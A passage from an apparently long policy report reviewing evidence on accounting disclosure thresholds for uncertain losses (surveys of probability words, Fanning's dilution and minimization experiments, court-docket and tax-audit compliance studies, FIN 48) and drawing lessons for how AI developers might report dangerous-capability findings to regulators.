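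The gap probably arises because the rule gives an everyday phrase a technical meaning. In ordinary English, a "reasonable possibility" means a fairly good chance, and few people would use the phrase for a 15% chance. Doupnik and Richter report that Davidson found the same gap in 1989 among accountants and accounting students. He thought "reasonably possible" was too close in meaning to "probable" and suggested replacing it with a word such as "sometimes". Reimers blamed the gap more on the attempt to sort all uncertainty into only three categories.

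Harrison and Tomassini (1989) asked 45 experienced auditors where they would draw the lines between "remote", "reasonably possible" and "probable" losses. Their answers varied little between kinds of loss, but they agreed less about the line between "remote" and "reasonably possible" than about the line between "reasonably possible" and "probable". The lower line matters most here because it determines whether a company discloses a loss at all.

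In 2008, the FASB proposed lowering the threshold for disclosure from "at least reasonably possible" to "more than remote". The two phrases were already equivalent under its own definitions, so the proposal could change what companies disclosed only because people didn't treat them as equivalent. IAS 37 avoids this problem by requiring disclosure unless the chance is remote, so it doesn't need to name the tier where disclosure is required. An AI rule could do the same by stating only the minimum probability for disclosure.

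Most of these surveys asked what a word means, not whether the respondent would disclose a 25% risk. An auditor who consults the rule would see the definition and might apply it, but readers of accounts are less likely to know it. Capriotti and Waldrup asked their loan officers to pick the rule's definition of each tier word from five options. The share who chose correctly was 61% for "remote", 32% for "reasonably possible" and 18% for "probable", slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

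### Convenient readings of a vague rule

When wording can be read in several ways, people may choose the reading that suits them. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) tested this in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*. They gave experienced auditors a case in which a client wanted to use an aggressive accounting method, meaning one that made its finances look better. The deciding question was whether the client could "reasonably estimate" how much of the money owed to it would never be paid.

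Some auditors in the experiment read that their firm ran a high risk of fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation over this audit, while others read that the risk was moderate. The experiment also varied the accounting rule. Some auditors had to apply FAS 5 and others FAS 77, a rule about selling the right to collect such debts. Under FAS 5, an auditor who wanted to allow the aggressive method had to find that the client could not estimate the amount, since the client would otherwise have to record the loss. Under FAS 77, an auditor who wanted to allow that method had to find that the client could estimate the amount.

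Auditors who faced a moderate risk tended to allow the aggressive method under both rules, and those who faced a high risk tended to require the conservative one. In each case they interpreted "reasonably estimate" in whichever way supported their choice. Their decisions mostly followed their incentives. If they had simply held different views about how well the debts could be estimated, switching the rule should have switched their decisions.

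The same thing could happen with a safety threshold. Suppose a developer must report a model that "materially" helps someone make a biological weapon. Staff could interpret the same test results honestly and still disagree, with those who want to release the model deciding that the help is not material and those who fear a lawsuit deciding that it is.

Other experiments suggest that the order in which people receive information affects how they interpret it. In a study by Wilks that Fanning (2011) reviews in *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds*, auditors evaluated 20 pieces of evidence about whether a client could stay in business. Those who learned their boss's opinion before looking at the evidence interpreted both the individual pieces and the overall case more in line with that opinion than those who learned it afterwards. An AI developer could reduce this effect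 by having evaluators write down their conclusions before they hear what management hopes to do with the model.

Asking people to justify a choice may not help. Kadous and colleagues found that requiring auditors to assess the quality of several accounting methods made them more likely to accept the aggressive method that the client preferred. Regulators had expected this requirement to make auditors more independent.

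More precise rules may not help either. *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting* cites a 2011 experiment by Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis in which people who prepare accounts reported more aggressively when the rules were more precise. With a precise threshold, people know exactly what they have to get under, as in Dye's model. Cuccia and colleagues also found that tax professionals used vagueness in either the rule or the facts to justify what their clients wanted. If an AI rule set an exact cut-off of 50 points on a test, people could therefore argue about how the test was run instead of what the rule means.

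### More lawsuits, less perceived risk

Readers of disclosures may also react less strongly to a more probable loss. Capriotti and Waldrup had each loan officer rate the risk of lending to a manufacturer, then read about a possible loss from a lawsuit and rate the risk again. Some read a tier word and others a range of percentages. With the two formats combined, a "remote" loss raised the rating by an average of 0.64 points, a "reasonably possible" one by 1.60 and a "probable" one by 1.06. In later telephone interviews, some officers said they had assumed the company had already recorded the probable loss in its accounts. The difference between the top two tiers could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the explanation is plausible, since a reader can also infer from a tier word what the company should have done about the risk. Percentages raised the ratings more than words did, by 1.38 points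 compared with 0.87.

Fanning studied how readers' judgments change when a lower disclosure threshold adds unlikely losses to a likelier one. She recruited 150 people from business courses, mostly MBA students. They averaged about seven years of professional experience, and 95% had invested in shares or planned to. Each read three years of financial statements from a fictional pharmaceutical company and then a note on its lawsuits. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the disclosed lawsuits were to cause a material loss.

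Fanning paid participants in one of three ways. "Long" investors chose one of two companies and earned $15 if it did better than the other, or $5 if it did worse. "Short" investors also chose a company but earned the $15 if it did worse, like someone who bets on a falling share price. "Prospective" investors had no stake in either company and earned a flat $10 for their assessment. Participants saw the same financial statements whichever company they evaluated.

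She also wrote three versions of the note on lawsuits. The first described one lawsuit in which a material loss was "reasonably possible". The second began with the same lawsuit and added three others in which the chance was "slightly more than remote", each under its own label. In the third, she kept the same four lawsuits but played them down. She opened it with a remark about how often people sue drug companies and stressed that the accounting rule required disclosure at a very low probability. She also dropped the separate labels and put the "reasonably possible" lawsuit in the middle. Both longer versions still gave the likelihood of a loss for every lawsuit.

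| Average rating of the risk (0 to 10) | One serious lawsuit | Serious lawsuit plus three unlikely ones | Same four lawsuits, played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short investors | 7.18 | 7.43 | 4.76 |
| Prospective investors | 6.73 | 5.54 | 4.93 |
| Long investors | 4.92 | 4.95 | 4.75 |

With one lawsuit, the investors' ratings roughly matched their financial interests. Adding three lawsuits in plain form hardly changed the ratings of those with money at stake, but the prospective investors' average fell from 6.73 to 5.54. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which weak evidence reduces the influence of strong evidence when it should add to it or leave it unchanged.

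The fall is a mistake, because extra lawsuits can't make a loss from the whole set less likely. Suppose the serious lawsuit has a 50% chance of causing a material loss and each of the other three has a 15% chance. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one material loss is 1 − 0.5 × 0.85³, or about 69%. A reader who averages the four probabilities instead gets about 24%. Fanning attributes the mistake to people comparing the note as a whole with their mental picture of a ruinous lawsuit. A note with one serious case fits that picture well, but adding three weak cases makes it look more like a list of nuisance claims.

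She asked only about the lawsuits described in the note. This rules out the innocent explanation that readers of the short version assumed the company had minor lawsuits it hadn't mentioned and added something for those.

The evidence for dilution is modest. The comparison is between 19 people who read about one lawsuit and 18 who read about four, and the p-value of 0.040 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a fall in the ratings as evidence. A test that allowed for a change in either direction would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Earlier experiments in psychology and auditing also support the idea.

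### Playing down the whole list

The third version had a larger effect. Short investors earned more if the company did badly, so they had a reason to look for trouble, yet their average rating fell from 7.43 to 4.76 when the company played down the same four lawsuits. That left them level with the long investors. A drop this large would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time.

Fanning had tested two competing theories. According to one, people resist persuasion that conflicts with their goals, so the short investors should have become suspicious and rated the risk higher. According to the other, emphasis works on almost everyone because it changes which facts people consider important. The results support the second theory. Inattention doesn't seem to explain them, since 89% of all participants correctly recalled whether they had read about one lawsuit or four, and excluding the rest didn't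 change the findings.

Before the main experiment, Fanning showed both four-lawsuit versions to 29 accounting students. All identified the played-down version as less objective, and on a scale from 0 to 10 they rated it 8.17 for how strategic it was, compared with 4.48 for the plain version. The students could compare the versions side by side, but participants in the main experiment saw only one. A regulator that received reports in a standard format from several developers would be closer to the students' position, because it could compare the reports.

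The published version of the study, Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey's *Unintended consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds* (2015), calls the tactic "minimization". A company can present a long list as trivia that the rule forced it to disclose, and the low threshold makes the excuse believable. However, the 2011 experiment had no version in which the company played down the serious lawsuit when it was disclosed on its own, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on a low threshold. The played-down note also combined several tactics, so the results don't show whether the introduction, the missing labels or the order had the most effect.

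### From investors to AI evaluators

Of Fanning's three groups, prospective investors are the most like a regulator because they had no stake in the company and had a reason to be objective. They were the only group whose ratings fell when she added the unlikely lawsuits in plain form. Fanning also cites experiments in which greater mental effort made some biases stronger, so trying harder may not protect a regulator from this effect.

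Training may make readers harder to sway through selective emphasis. Fanning's review cites Druckman's finding that emphasis affects experts less than other people, though it still affects them. In an experiment by Tan and Yip-Ow, auditors reviewing a colleague's work gave less weight to the colleague's conclusion when the supporting papers stressed only favourable evidence. Kaplan and colleagues found that auditors became less accepting of managers' self-serving messages as they gained experience. A technical evaluator at a government agency may be similarly hard to persuade. Unlike Fanning's participants, the evaluator can also ask for the underlying data and take weeks over a report.

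Dilution also depends on the kind of decision readers make. Fanning asked for a single rating of all the lawsuits together, which encourages readers to average them. A regulator that has to decide separately about each dangerous-capability finding has less opportunity to let the minor ones dilute the serious one. Dilution would be a bigger danger for a journalist or legislator who reads a long system card and forms one general impression.

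The unlikely lawsuits in Fanning's experiment were also fairly trivial. An unlikely AI risk may be the worst one on the list, and by the cost-benefit formula p* = C/B it may deserve disclosure at a probability of 0.1%. Her results are a reason to limit the space given to minor risks, but they don't justify leaving out severe risks because they are improbable. She also didn't test how readers would react to an unlikely catastrophe, which might weaken their impression of the other risks or make all the risks look worse.

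No experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to have tested how people read AI developers' risk reports or the probability words in them. One could easily adapt Fanning's design to do so. The first group of evaluators would read a single serious finding, the result of the invented test on biology students. A second group would read it alongside three minor findings, and a third would read all four findings played down. A fourth group, which Fanning's study lacked, would read only the serious finding, played down.

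## What companies disclosed under the three-tier rule

The tier words leave companies a lot of room for interpretation. Surveys and experiments can't show how companies use that room when someone sues them, so a researcher has to compare company filings with a list of the companies' risks that somebody else compiled. Filings alone contain only the risks that companies chose to mention. If an annual report describes four lawsuits, a reader can't tell whether the company faces four or forty.

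Most studies of uncertain losses started from company filings, so they missed any lawsuit the filings left out. A few researchers have found lists outside the filings, in the records of the federal courts, the tax authority and the environmental regulator.

### Lawsuits on the court docket

American federal courts keep a docket for every case, whether or not the defendant tells its shareholders about it. Billings, Petrovits and Wang (2021), in *The scale and scope of corporate litigation exposure*, used these dockets to find lawsuits that began between 2006 and 2016 and concerned subjects likely to matter to a public company, such as patents, pollution, pay and discrimination. They matched the defendants' names to a list of public companies and their subsidiaries, which left 75,421 lawsuits against 3,230 companies. Because a lawsuit can name several companies, and each must decide separately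 whether to disclose it, they counted every pairing of a lawsuit with a company, 90,255 in all. They then looked for each pairing in a commercial database of lawsuits that appear in SEC filings.

The companies disclosed 2,709 of the 90,255 lawsuits, or 3%. Adding those disclosed by someone else, such as the plaintiff or another defendant, raises the total to 5,803, or 6%.

| Type of lawsuit | Number | Company disclosed it | Company lost in court | Company settled |
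|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 33,839 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 45% |
| Intellectual property | 24,175 | 7.4% | 3.4% | 32% |
| Labour | 14,701 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 45% |
| Antitrust | 7,758 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Product liability | 5,696 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 35% |
| Environmental | 4,086 | 2.8% | 16.6% | 27% |
| All | 90,255 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 38% |

The odds of losing in court don't explain why companies disclosed some types of case more often than others. They disclosed fewer than 3% of environmental cases, though they lost about one in six, a far higher share than for any other type. They disclosed 7.4% of intellectual property cases but lost less than half that share. Part of the reason may be that a company that loses a patent case may have to stop using the technology as well as pay damages.

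### Why 3% is not a compliance rate

Billings and colleagues warn that the possible losses from many of the undisclosed lawsuits may have been immaterial or remote, so the rule may not have required companies to disclose them. More than a third of the sample consists of civil rights cases, mostly about employment, and the cost of losing one would be very small for a large company.

Plaintiffs can also demand absurd sums. In a discussion with a securities lawyer, published as *Litigation Contingency Reporting* (Young and Carnall, 2011), the SEC accountant Wayne Carnall recalled that someone in Indonesia had once sued him for $1 billion. He would have classified the loss as remote, and he ended up losing nothing.

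Companies disclosed 2,709 of the 90,255 lawsuits. Assuming the rule required all of those disclosures, compliance would be 77% if it required 3,500 in total and 10% if it required 27,000. The court dockets are consistent with either figure, because they don't record how likely a loss looked at the time or how much it would have cost.

Counting lawsuits one at a time also misses those that companies disclose in groups. Billings and colleagues separately examined 193,712 personal injury lawsuits over products and found that companies disclosed only 77 of them, or 0.04%. But Johnson & Johnson, which had 41,958 such cases pending in 2016, later told investors about roughly 25,000 people who blamed its talcum powder for cancer and other injuries, describing their claims together instead of listing each one. This is a sensible way to report thousands of similar claims, much like the kettle warranties.

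Among lawsuits in the main sample with known outcomes, companies lost or settled 41% of those they didn't disclose and 45% of those they did. They lost only about 3% of the undisclosed lawsuits in court, but settlements usually cost money too, so the undisclosed lawsuits were not, on average, remote risks. If the companies were justified in not disclosing them, the main reason must be that the sums were small, which outsiders can rarely check because most settlement amounts are secret. The comparison is rough because the court data give an outcome only for the first defendant named in each case, and the researchers assumed that it applied to the others.

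### When companies spoke up, and which ones

Companies made 60% of their disclosures within 90 days of the start of the lawsuit, about the time between two quarterly reports, and 85% within a year. Billings and colleagues conclude that companies base their disclosure decisions mostly on the type of claim and the circumstances in which it arrives, not on how the case unfolds.

This is surprising under the three-tier rule, because a case should move up the tiers as the evidence against the company mounts. However, the SEC's Item 103 requires companies to report material pending cases whatever the odds of a loss, and the researchers counted a mention under either rule as a disclosure. Companies may have made many of the early disclosures to comply with Item 103.

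The record is worse for lawsuits that companies went on to lose. Companies disclosed 182 of these 2,533 cases, 28 of them only after the case had ended, so they warned investors before the outcome in about 6% of cases. Some of the other losses must have been trivial, and some may have looked unlikely until the verdict.

Companies with more debt disclosed fewer of their lawsuits. Debt averaged 21% of assets for the disclosed lawsuits and 28% for the rest, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for size, profitability and industry. It was strongest for lawsuits that the company lost and not statistically significant for those it won. Billings and colleagues suggest that some indebted companies hide likely losses to look safer to lenders. The pattern fits this explanation, except that in the personal injury cases the companies that disclosed had more debt than the others,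 which is weak evidence because there were only 77 disclosures.

SEC letters seem to have helped a little. SEC staff write to companies whose filings raise questions, and companies that had received such a letter about lawsuits or uncertain losses were more likely to disclose a new lawsuit the following year. However, this held only for cases that were settled, not for those the company lost. The letters were also overwhelmingly about the quality of existing disclosures. SEC accountants, like researchers, cannot see what a company left out of its filing. Carnall's division had about 200 accountants to review more than 12,000 companies.

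Companies were also more likely to disclose a lawsuit when investors could learn about it elsewhere. Another party disclosed 26% of the lawsuits that companies disclosed, but only 2% of those they didn't. News coverage was also associated with disclosure once the researchers allowed for company size and the number of lawsuits. Dye's model predicts something like this, because silence protects a company only while outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose.

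Serious lawsuits also attract more attention from everyone, so some of the association may reflect the size of the case. When a company and another party both disclosed a lawsuit, the company did so first about half the time, so companies weren't always reacting to others.

### Tax claims and polluted sites

A tax authority's claim includes a dollar amount that researchers can compare with the company's income, which a court docket often lacks. Gleason and Mills (2002), in *Materiality and Contingent Tax Liability Reporting*, obtained confidential audit data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for 100 large industrial companies from 1987 to 1995. They compared the IRS's claims for unpaid tax with the notes to the companies' accounts. The companies often failed to disclose claims larger than 5% of income, the level above which a common rule of thumb treats an amount as material.

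This is stronger evidence of under-disclosure than the 3% figure, because the claims were large and the IRS had already made them. It still isn't proof, because a company might reasonably expect to settle a claim for much less than the IRS first demanded, and 5% is a convention, not part of the accounting rule.

Gleason and Mills found that larger claims were more likely to appear in the notes, but the very largest claims accounted for most of this effect. Companies seemed to judge materiality against something stable, such as their assets or normal income, instead of the current year's profit. This standard was more lenient than the rule of thumb in a year of poor profits. Companies also recorded larger amounts in their accounts when they expected larger losses. In a working-paper version, *Reporting and Recording of Contingent Tax Liabilities*, the researchers viewed the companies more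 favorably. Disclosure rose with both the IRS's claim and the final settlement, which they took to mean that reporting was consistent with FAS 5. Both readings can be true, since companies can disclose more as claims grow and still leave out some that are large enough to require disclosure.

*Factors Influencing Firms' Disclosures about Environmental Liabilities* (Barth, McNichols and Wilson, 1997) made the same kind of comparison for pollution. Billings and colleagues describe its sample as 257 companies in the chemical, appliance, car and utility industries. Many companies in such industries faced bills under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up heavily contaminated land. The researchers used records from the Environmental Protection Agency and other public sources to measure each company's situation, then examined what it had written in its annual reports.

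They found that disclosure depended on regulation and enforcement, what managers knew, lawsuits and negotiations, the company's need to raise money, and other regulatory pressure. Among the things managers knew, uncertainty about how the parties would share the bill had a significant effect, but uncertainty about the contaminated site itself did not. The accounting rule excuses companies from giving a figure they cannot estimate, so one might have expected both kinds of uncertainty to matter. The influence of negotiations and fundraising suggests that companies also considered who would read the disclosure and what it might cost them.

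The more often a company raised money from the public, the more it disclosed about its Superfund sites. Indebted companies disclosed fewer lawsuits, but the two findings are compatible. Investors about to buy new shares or bonds tend to ask questions, while a company that has already borrowed may prefer not to alarm its lenders.

### Just before a lawsuit ends

Companies that follow the tiers should disclose most fully shortly before a material lawsuit ends, when they know most about their chances. In *Are Revisions to SFAS No. 5 Needed?* (2010), Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer found that companies did not always disclose such a lawsuit even immediately before it was resolved. Fesler and Hagler had reported the same problem in 1989. Hennes's *Disclosure of Contingent Legal Liabilities* (2014) examined employment discrimination lawsuits and found that most companies gave no figures for how much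 they might lose. Billings and colleagues summarise all three studies and note that the samples generally came from company filings, so they could miss lawsuits that companies never mentioned.

A company can sometimes omit a loss estimate without violating the rule. Claims Journal's *SEC Wants Fuller Disclosure of Lawsuit Costs* (2010) reports that Carnall accepted that a company can't estimate its losses a week or two after a lawsuit arrives, but was "far more skeptical as time goes on".

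Lawyers have a good reason to resist giving figures. Young warned that if a company records a probable loss and discloses the amount, the plaintiff can treat it as a confession. Several senior accountants at large companies told Carnall that they agreed with the SEC about what the notes should contain, but that their lawyers would not let them touch the note on uncertain losses. Some under-disclosure may therefore come from how companies divide the work, even when their accountants understand the rule.

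### Losses that skip the middle tier

Court dockets don't show losses that begin with a faulty part or a government investigation. In April 2012, a General Motors engineer told his supervisor that a defective ignition switch had probably kept airbags from opening in some crashes. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the power steering and could disable the airbags. The supervisor told a senior manager and a company lawyer the same day, but the accountants didn't hear about it until November 2013, according to the SEC's *General Motors Charged With Accounting Control Failures* (2017).

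The SEC's *In the Matter of General Motors Company* (2017) explains why the company's accountants had no consistent way to consider recalls that were only reasonably possible, the middle tier of the rule. Engineers investigated suspected defects and passed those they thought serious enough to the committees that decided on recalls. The accountants normally learned of a defect when it was then added to an "Emerging Issues List". By that stage, General Motors generally considered a recall probable and its cost estimable, so its procedures often left out the middle tier for large recalls.

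Outsiders knew about the problem before the accountants did. In April 2013, a lawyer in a crash lawsuit presented evidence that a part in the switch differed between model years, and an expert hired by General Motors confirmed it in July. The company recorded about $41 million for recall costs in December and announced the recall of 619,122 vehicles in February 2014. It later changed its procedures so that accountants would hear about possible recalls earlier.

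The SEC charged General Motors with inadequate accounting controls, not with misleading investors, and the company paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. After tax, the recorded cost was less than 0.7% of the year's profit. National Law Review's *A Generally Accepted Accounting Principles Happy Month in SEC Enforcement* (2017) cites the case as a sign that the SEC would act even when the accounts contained no material error. The case therefore establishes that the people responsible for deciding whether to disclose the defect in 2012 never had the chance to decide, but it doesn't establish that General Motors should have disclosed it then.

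SEC staff have long doubted that losses skip the middle tier, "reasonably possible". Billings and colleagues quote a commentator, cited in Whitehouse (2017), who described the SEC's suspicion of companies "going from remote to probable in the blink of an eye". According to Compliance Week, Nili Shah, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, thought it unlikely that a case could be too uncertain to estimate and then settle so quickly. Carnall explained that when a large settlement appears, his staff go back through earlier filings and ask when the company recorded the loss and whether it had been reasonably possible before. Some companies recorded losses from foreign bribery cases only around the time they settled, even though they had reported the cases to the SEC themselves and had known for some time that they would at least have to hand back the profits.

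Mylan fits this suspicion better than General Motors does, because its executives knew how the EpiPen investigation was going. Six days before Mylan filed its August 2016 report, the Justice Department rejected its settlement offer and asked for much more. The SEC also alleged that Mylan's silence was inconsistent with how it had treated similar matters, including investigations into the pricing and classification of its other drugs. Mylan sold debt to investors in December 2015 and June 2016 without disclosing the investigation.

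WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Charges Against Director and Former Executive Officers* (2022) describes a later case, in which a company's annual report, filed in April 2018, left out a pending SEC investigation. The SEC had conducted the investigation itself, so it could date when a material loss became reasonably possible, the rule's middle tier. It argued that this had happened by the time of the filing, because its staff had told the company they intended to recommend charges and a penalty, and settlement talks had broken down.

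A sudden settlement isn't always suspicious. If a company faces 100 lawsuits, each with a 5% chance of a loss, it can expect about five losses that it was right to call remote. A regulator that works backwards from settlements will see those five cases but not the other 95. Business Law Today adds that at some stages of a case, none of the three tiers may fit well.

A single lawsuit can also belong in all three tiers, as Carnall pointed out. Suppose a plaintiff demands $100 million. The company expects to pay $5 million, and courts have awarded up to $20 million in similar cases. The company should record $5 million, disclose that it could lose up to $15 million more, and may leave out the remaining $80 million as remote. Anyone who read the notes would know that a settlement of $18 million was possible, even though the company never thought it the most likely result.

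### Who keeps the record for AI

The best evidence on compliance comes from records that the disclosing company didn't control, such as a court docket, a tax audit or the Justice Department's side of a negotiation. AI developers run many of their most revealing tests themselves, on models nobody else can use yet, so outsiders can't tell whether a published dangerous-capability finding is the only one or one of thirty. A regulator could measure compliance only if someone other than the developer held a record of the underlying risks. For example, outside testers could send the regulator their results directly, or it could keep a confidential register in which developers enter each test before they know the result. The record would also have to show how serious each finding was and how likely it was to lead to harm, or the resulting figure would be as hard to interpret as the 3%.

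## What happened when thresholds were changed

Court dockets and tax audits show how companies behave under one threshold, but anyone designing a rule also needs to know how they would behave under another. The closest thing to a test is to compare disclosures from before and after a rule changed. If readers could predict losses better from the later disclosures, the new threshold may have made disclosures more informative.

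A proper test would also need similar companies that the change didn't affect, so that researchers could separate its effect from the effects of other events in the same period. American disclosure rules rarely leave such a group, because they usually apply to every public company at about the same date. None of the four changes below supports a firm causal conclusion, and one never took effect.

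| Change | Old trigger | New trigger | Evidence on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss contingencies, drafts of 2008 and 2010 | Loss more than remote | Also some remote losses, if severe | None, since the FASB adopted neither draft |
| Uncertain tax positions, 2007 | Three-tier rule, applied in different ways | Uniform test at 50% | Before and after |
| Environmental cases, 2020 | $100,000 in expected sanctions | $300,000, or a higher line the company picks | Only case studies of related rules |
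| Cyber incidents, 2023 | No specific rule | Any material incident, within four business days of that judgement | Before and after, plus share prices |

### Two attempts to reach remote but severe losses

The FASB tried twice to make companies disclose remote losses that could cripple them. Investors had complained that the existing rules did not give them "sufficient information in a timely manner" to judge future losses, according to WilmerHale's *FASB Proposes Expanded Disclosure Standard for Loss Contingencies*. On 5 June 2008, the FASB published a draft that widened the rule for disclosing losses but did not change the rule for recording them.

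The draft would have required a company to disclose even a remote loss if it expected the matter to end within a year and the loss could have a "severe impact", according to CCBJ's *Proposed Revisions To FAS 5 Standards For Disclosure Of Loss Contingencies*. The draft defined "severe" as significant financial disruption to the company's normal functioning, according to a separate CCBJ interview.

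Suppose a plaintiff demands $2 billion from a drug company that puts its chance of losing at 3%, which makes the expected loss $60 million. The old rule let the company say nothing. The draft would have required it to disclose the case if the trial was eight months away but not if it was eighteen months away, even though the expected loss is the same.

The draft would also have required companies to disclose much more detail about every lawsuit it covered. They would have had to state the amount the plaintiff demanded or, if the plaintiff had named no sum, estimate the most they could lose. They would also have had to assess the most likely outcome, explain their assumptions and describe any insurance.

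Treasury & Risk counted 231 comment letters by the August deadline, 207 critical of the proposal and 24 supportive. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, wrote that no other single issue "within memory" had drawn so large a response from its members so quickly (Financial Executives, *Legal Community Raises Alarm On FAS 5, Contingencies*, 2008). But these counts mostly reflect who chose to write, and the FASB's staff noted that people who use accounts, as opposed to preparing them, were generally supportive (Gibson Dunn, 2008).

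The lawyers mainly objected that plaintiffs would read the accounts too. Suppose a plaintiff would settle for $10 million, then reads in the notes that the company could lose $80 million and thinks $25 million is the most likely figure. The plaintiff would then be unlikely to accept $10 million. The article in CCBJ warned that such estimates would become the minimum for settlements, and that a company describing its own weak points would reveal its defence to its opponent.

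The FASB had foreseen some of this, and its draft let companies combine several lawsuits into one figure and, in "rare instances", leave out prejudicial details, though never the amount of the claim. Critics answered that a plaintiff could compare quarterly totals to work out what a large new case had added. They also feared that companies would lose the legal privilege protecting their lawyers' advice, and that shareholders would sue over forecasts that turned out wrong.

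Some investors thought the draft didn't go far enough. The lawyer for the Investor Environmental Health Network argued in Corporate Disclosure Alert (2008) that companies should disclose every potentially severe loss, however remote and however long it might take to resolve. As a compromise, he proposed letting companies describe the slower ones in words. His point about timing is consistent with the cost-benefit formula p* = C/B. A warning several years ahead may avert more harm than one shortly before a trial, so slow risks can deserve a lower threshold than fast ones.

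A second draft followed in the summer of 2010. It answered many of the objections but still covered remote losses that could have a severe impact because of their "nature, potential magnitude or potential timing" (quoted by Mondaq). It included these only where somebody had already made a claim. Companies would also have had to disclose the loss they had recorded in their accounts for each material case. Herrmann, the chief litigation lawyer at the insurance broker Aon, wrote in the column *Inside Straight* that in-house lawyers took this to mean telling plaintiffs how much the company expected to lose.

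This time the FASB received more than 300 letters. In November 2010 it suspended its work and told its staff to find out what the SEC and the auditors' regulator were doing about investors' complaints. The board dropped the project in July 2012. The only evidence on whether the change would have made disclosures more informative is Fanning's laboratory test of a lower threshold.

The dispute was more about what companies would have to disclose once they crossed the likelihood threshold than about the threshold itself. Even the hostile article in CCBJ accepted that companies could disclose more known or easily checked facts without serious harm. It objected to predictions. A rule for AI developers could therefore combine a low threshold with a factual report of which test the developer ran and what the model did, and leave the forecasting to a regulator. The FASB writes rules for published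 accounts, so it also had no way to keep a disclosure from the company's opponents, whereas an AI law can require a confidential report.

### A uniform test for tax reserves

The FASB changed the threshold for one kind of uncertain loss in FASB Interpretation No. 48 (FIN 48), which applies to financial years that began after 15 December 2006. FIN 48 covers uncertain tax positions, such as a deduction that the tax authority might reject. A company that takes such a position may record a tax reserve, which is a liability for tax it has saved so far but may have to pay later. Before FIN 48, companies applied FAS 5 to these positions in different ways. Some recorded a reserve only if they expected to lose, while others recorded one unless they were confident of winning.

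FIN 48 replaced these habits with a two-step test. A company first decides whether its position is more likely than not to survive on its legal merits, and must assume that the tax authority will examine the position and know all the relevant facts. If the position fails this test, the company reserves the whole tax saving. If it passes, the company works out the largest part of the saving that it has a better than 50% chance of keeping, and reserves the rest. The company must also publish a yearly table showing how its total reserves changed.

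Suppose a deduction saves $100 million and the dispute is all or nothing.

| Chance of winning if examined | Reserve | Expected payment if examined | Expected payment with a 25% chance of examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $100 million | $55 million | $13.75 million |
| 55% | $0 | $45 million | $11.25 million |

A ten-point difference in the legal odds changes the reserve from $100 million to nothing but barely changes the expected payment. Companies with the same odds now record the same reserve, which makes their accounts easier to compare. But readers can no longer tell a position with a 45% chance from one with a 5% chance. Reserves are also higher than what companies are likely to pay, because they are calculated on the assumption that the tax authority sees everything.

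In *Pre-Empting Disclosure?*, Blouin, Gleason, Mills and Sikes (2010) examined what companies did in the several months between the announcement of FIN 48 in mid-2006 and when it took effect. Tax authorities could have used the new tables to decide where to look, so companies had a reason to shrink their reserves first. They found signs that some companies did, by settling with tax authorities or by releasing reserves into profit.

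A settlement ends the dispute and leaves less risk to disclose, while a release of reserves changes only the accounts. A release may be threshold gaming, which means changing a measurement, classification, definition or date to stay on the preferred side of a threshold. It may also be honest, since a new rule prompts companies to review old reserves. The timing suggests that FIN 48 caused the reductions, but the researchers had no comparable group of American companies that were not subject to it.

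*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Robinson, Stomberg and Towery, 2016) found that companies' reported tax expense predicted their later tax payments less well under FIN 48's uniform test than before it. Companies also paid out only about a quarter of each dollar of reserves in settlements over the following three years, as one would expect from a rule that assumes every position gets a full examination. This too is a comparison over time, and the financial crisis began soon after the rule took effect, so FIN 48 may not account for all of the decline.

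A follow-up by Towery (2017), *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes*, gives more reason to doubt that confidential reporting will solve the problem. From 2010 the IRS required large companies to describe their uncertain tax positions on a confidential form, but generally only those for which they had recorded a reserve. Using confidential tax returns, Towery found that companies then recorded smaller reserves without claiming fewer tax benefits. Because recording a reserve triggered the reporting requirement, companies had a reason to avoid it.

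An AI rule could create the same incentive. If a developer must send a regulator a detailed report whenever its own staff conclude that a model has crossed a capability threshold, staff have a reason not to reach that conclusion. The incentive would be weaker if the duty depended on something the developer doesn't decide, such as the completion of a test.

FIN 48's assumption of a full examination also has a parallel in AI testing. A developer can estimate the chance of harm assuming a skilled attacker tries to misuse its model, or the overall chance of harm, which also depends on whether anybody tries. The first estimate is easier to compare between developers, but the second is a better forecast. A regulator that receives only one could easily mistake it for the other.

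### A dollar line for pollution cases

Item 103 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must tell investors outside their financial statements, sets a dollar threshold for disclosing environmental cases brought by a government. The threshold had been $100,000 since 1982. When the SEC raised it in 2020, it also let companies choose a higher threshold, provided they disclose it.

American consumer prices rose about 2.7-fold between 1982 and 2020, so raising the threshold to $300,000 did little more than make up for inflation. Letting companies choose a higher threshold was a bigger change, because a company with at least $100 million in current assets can now set its threshold at $1 million and leave out a $900,000 fine that it would have had to report in 2019.

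No study seems to have compared environmental disclosures before and after the change, so its effect on how informative they are is unknown. Reporting under the old threshold also seems to have been incomplete, since companies disclosed fewer than 3% of the environmental lawsuits found in court dockets. However, some of those lawsuits were brought by private plaintiffs, and the dollar trigger doesn't apply to such cases.

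The evidence is better on what happens when a rule has no dollar threshold. Georgiev (2017) argued in *Too Big to Disclose* that materiality creates blind spots at the largest companies because it measures an event against the size of the company. In 2011 Microsoft agreed to buy Skype for $8.5 billion, its largest deal to date and equal to 7.8% of its total assets. It did not report the key terms or file the agreement with the SEC. A company one-hundredth of Microsoft's size would have reached the same percentage with an $85 million deal.

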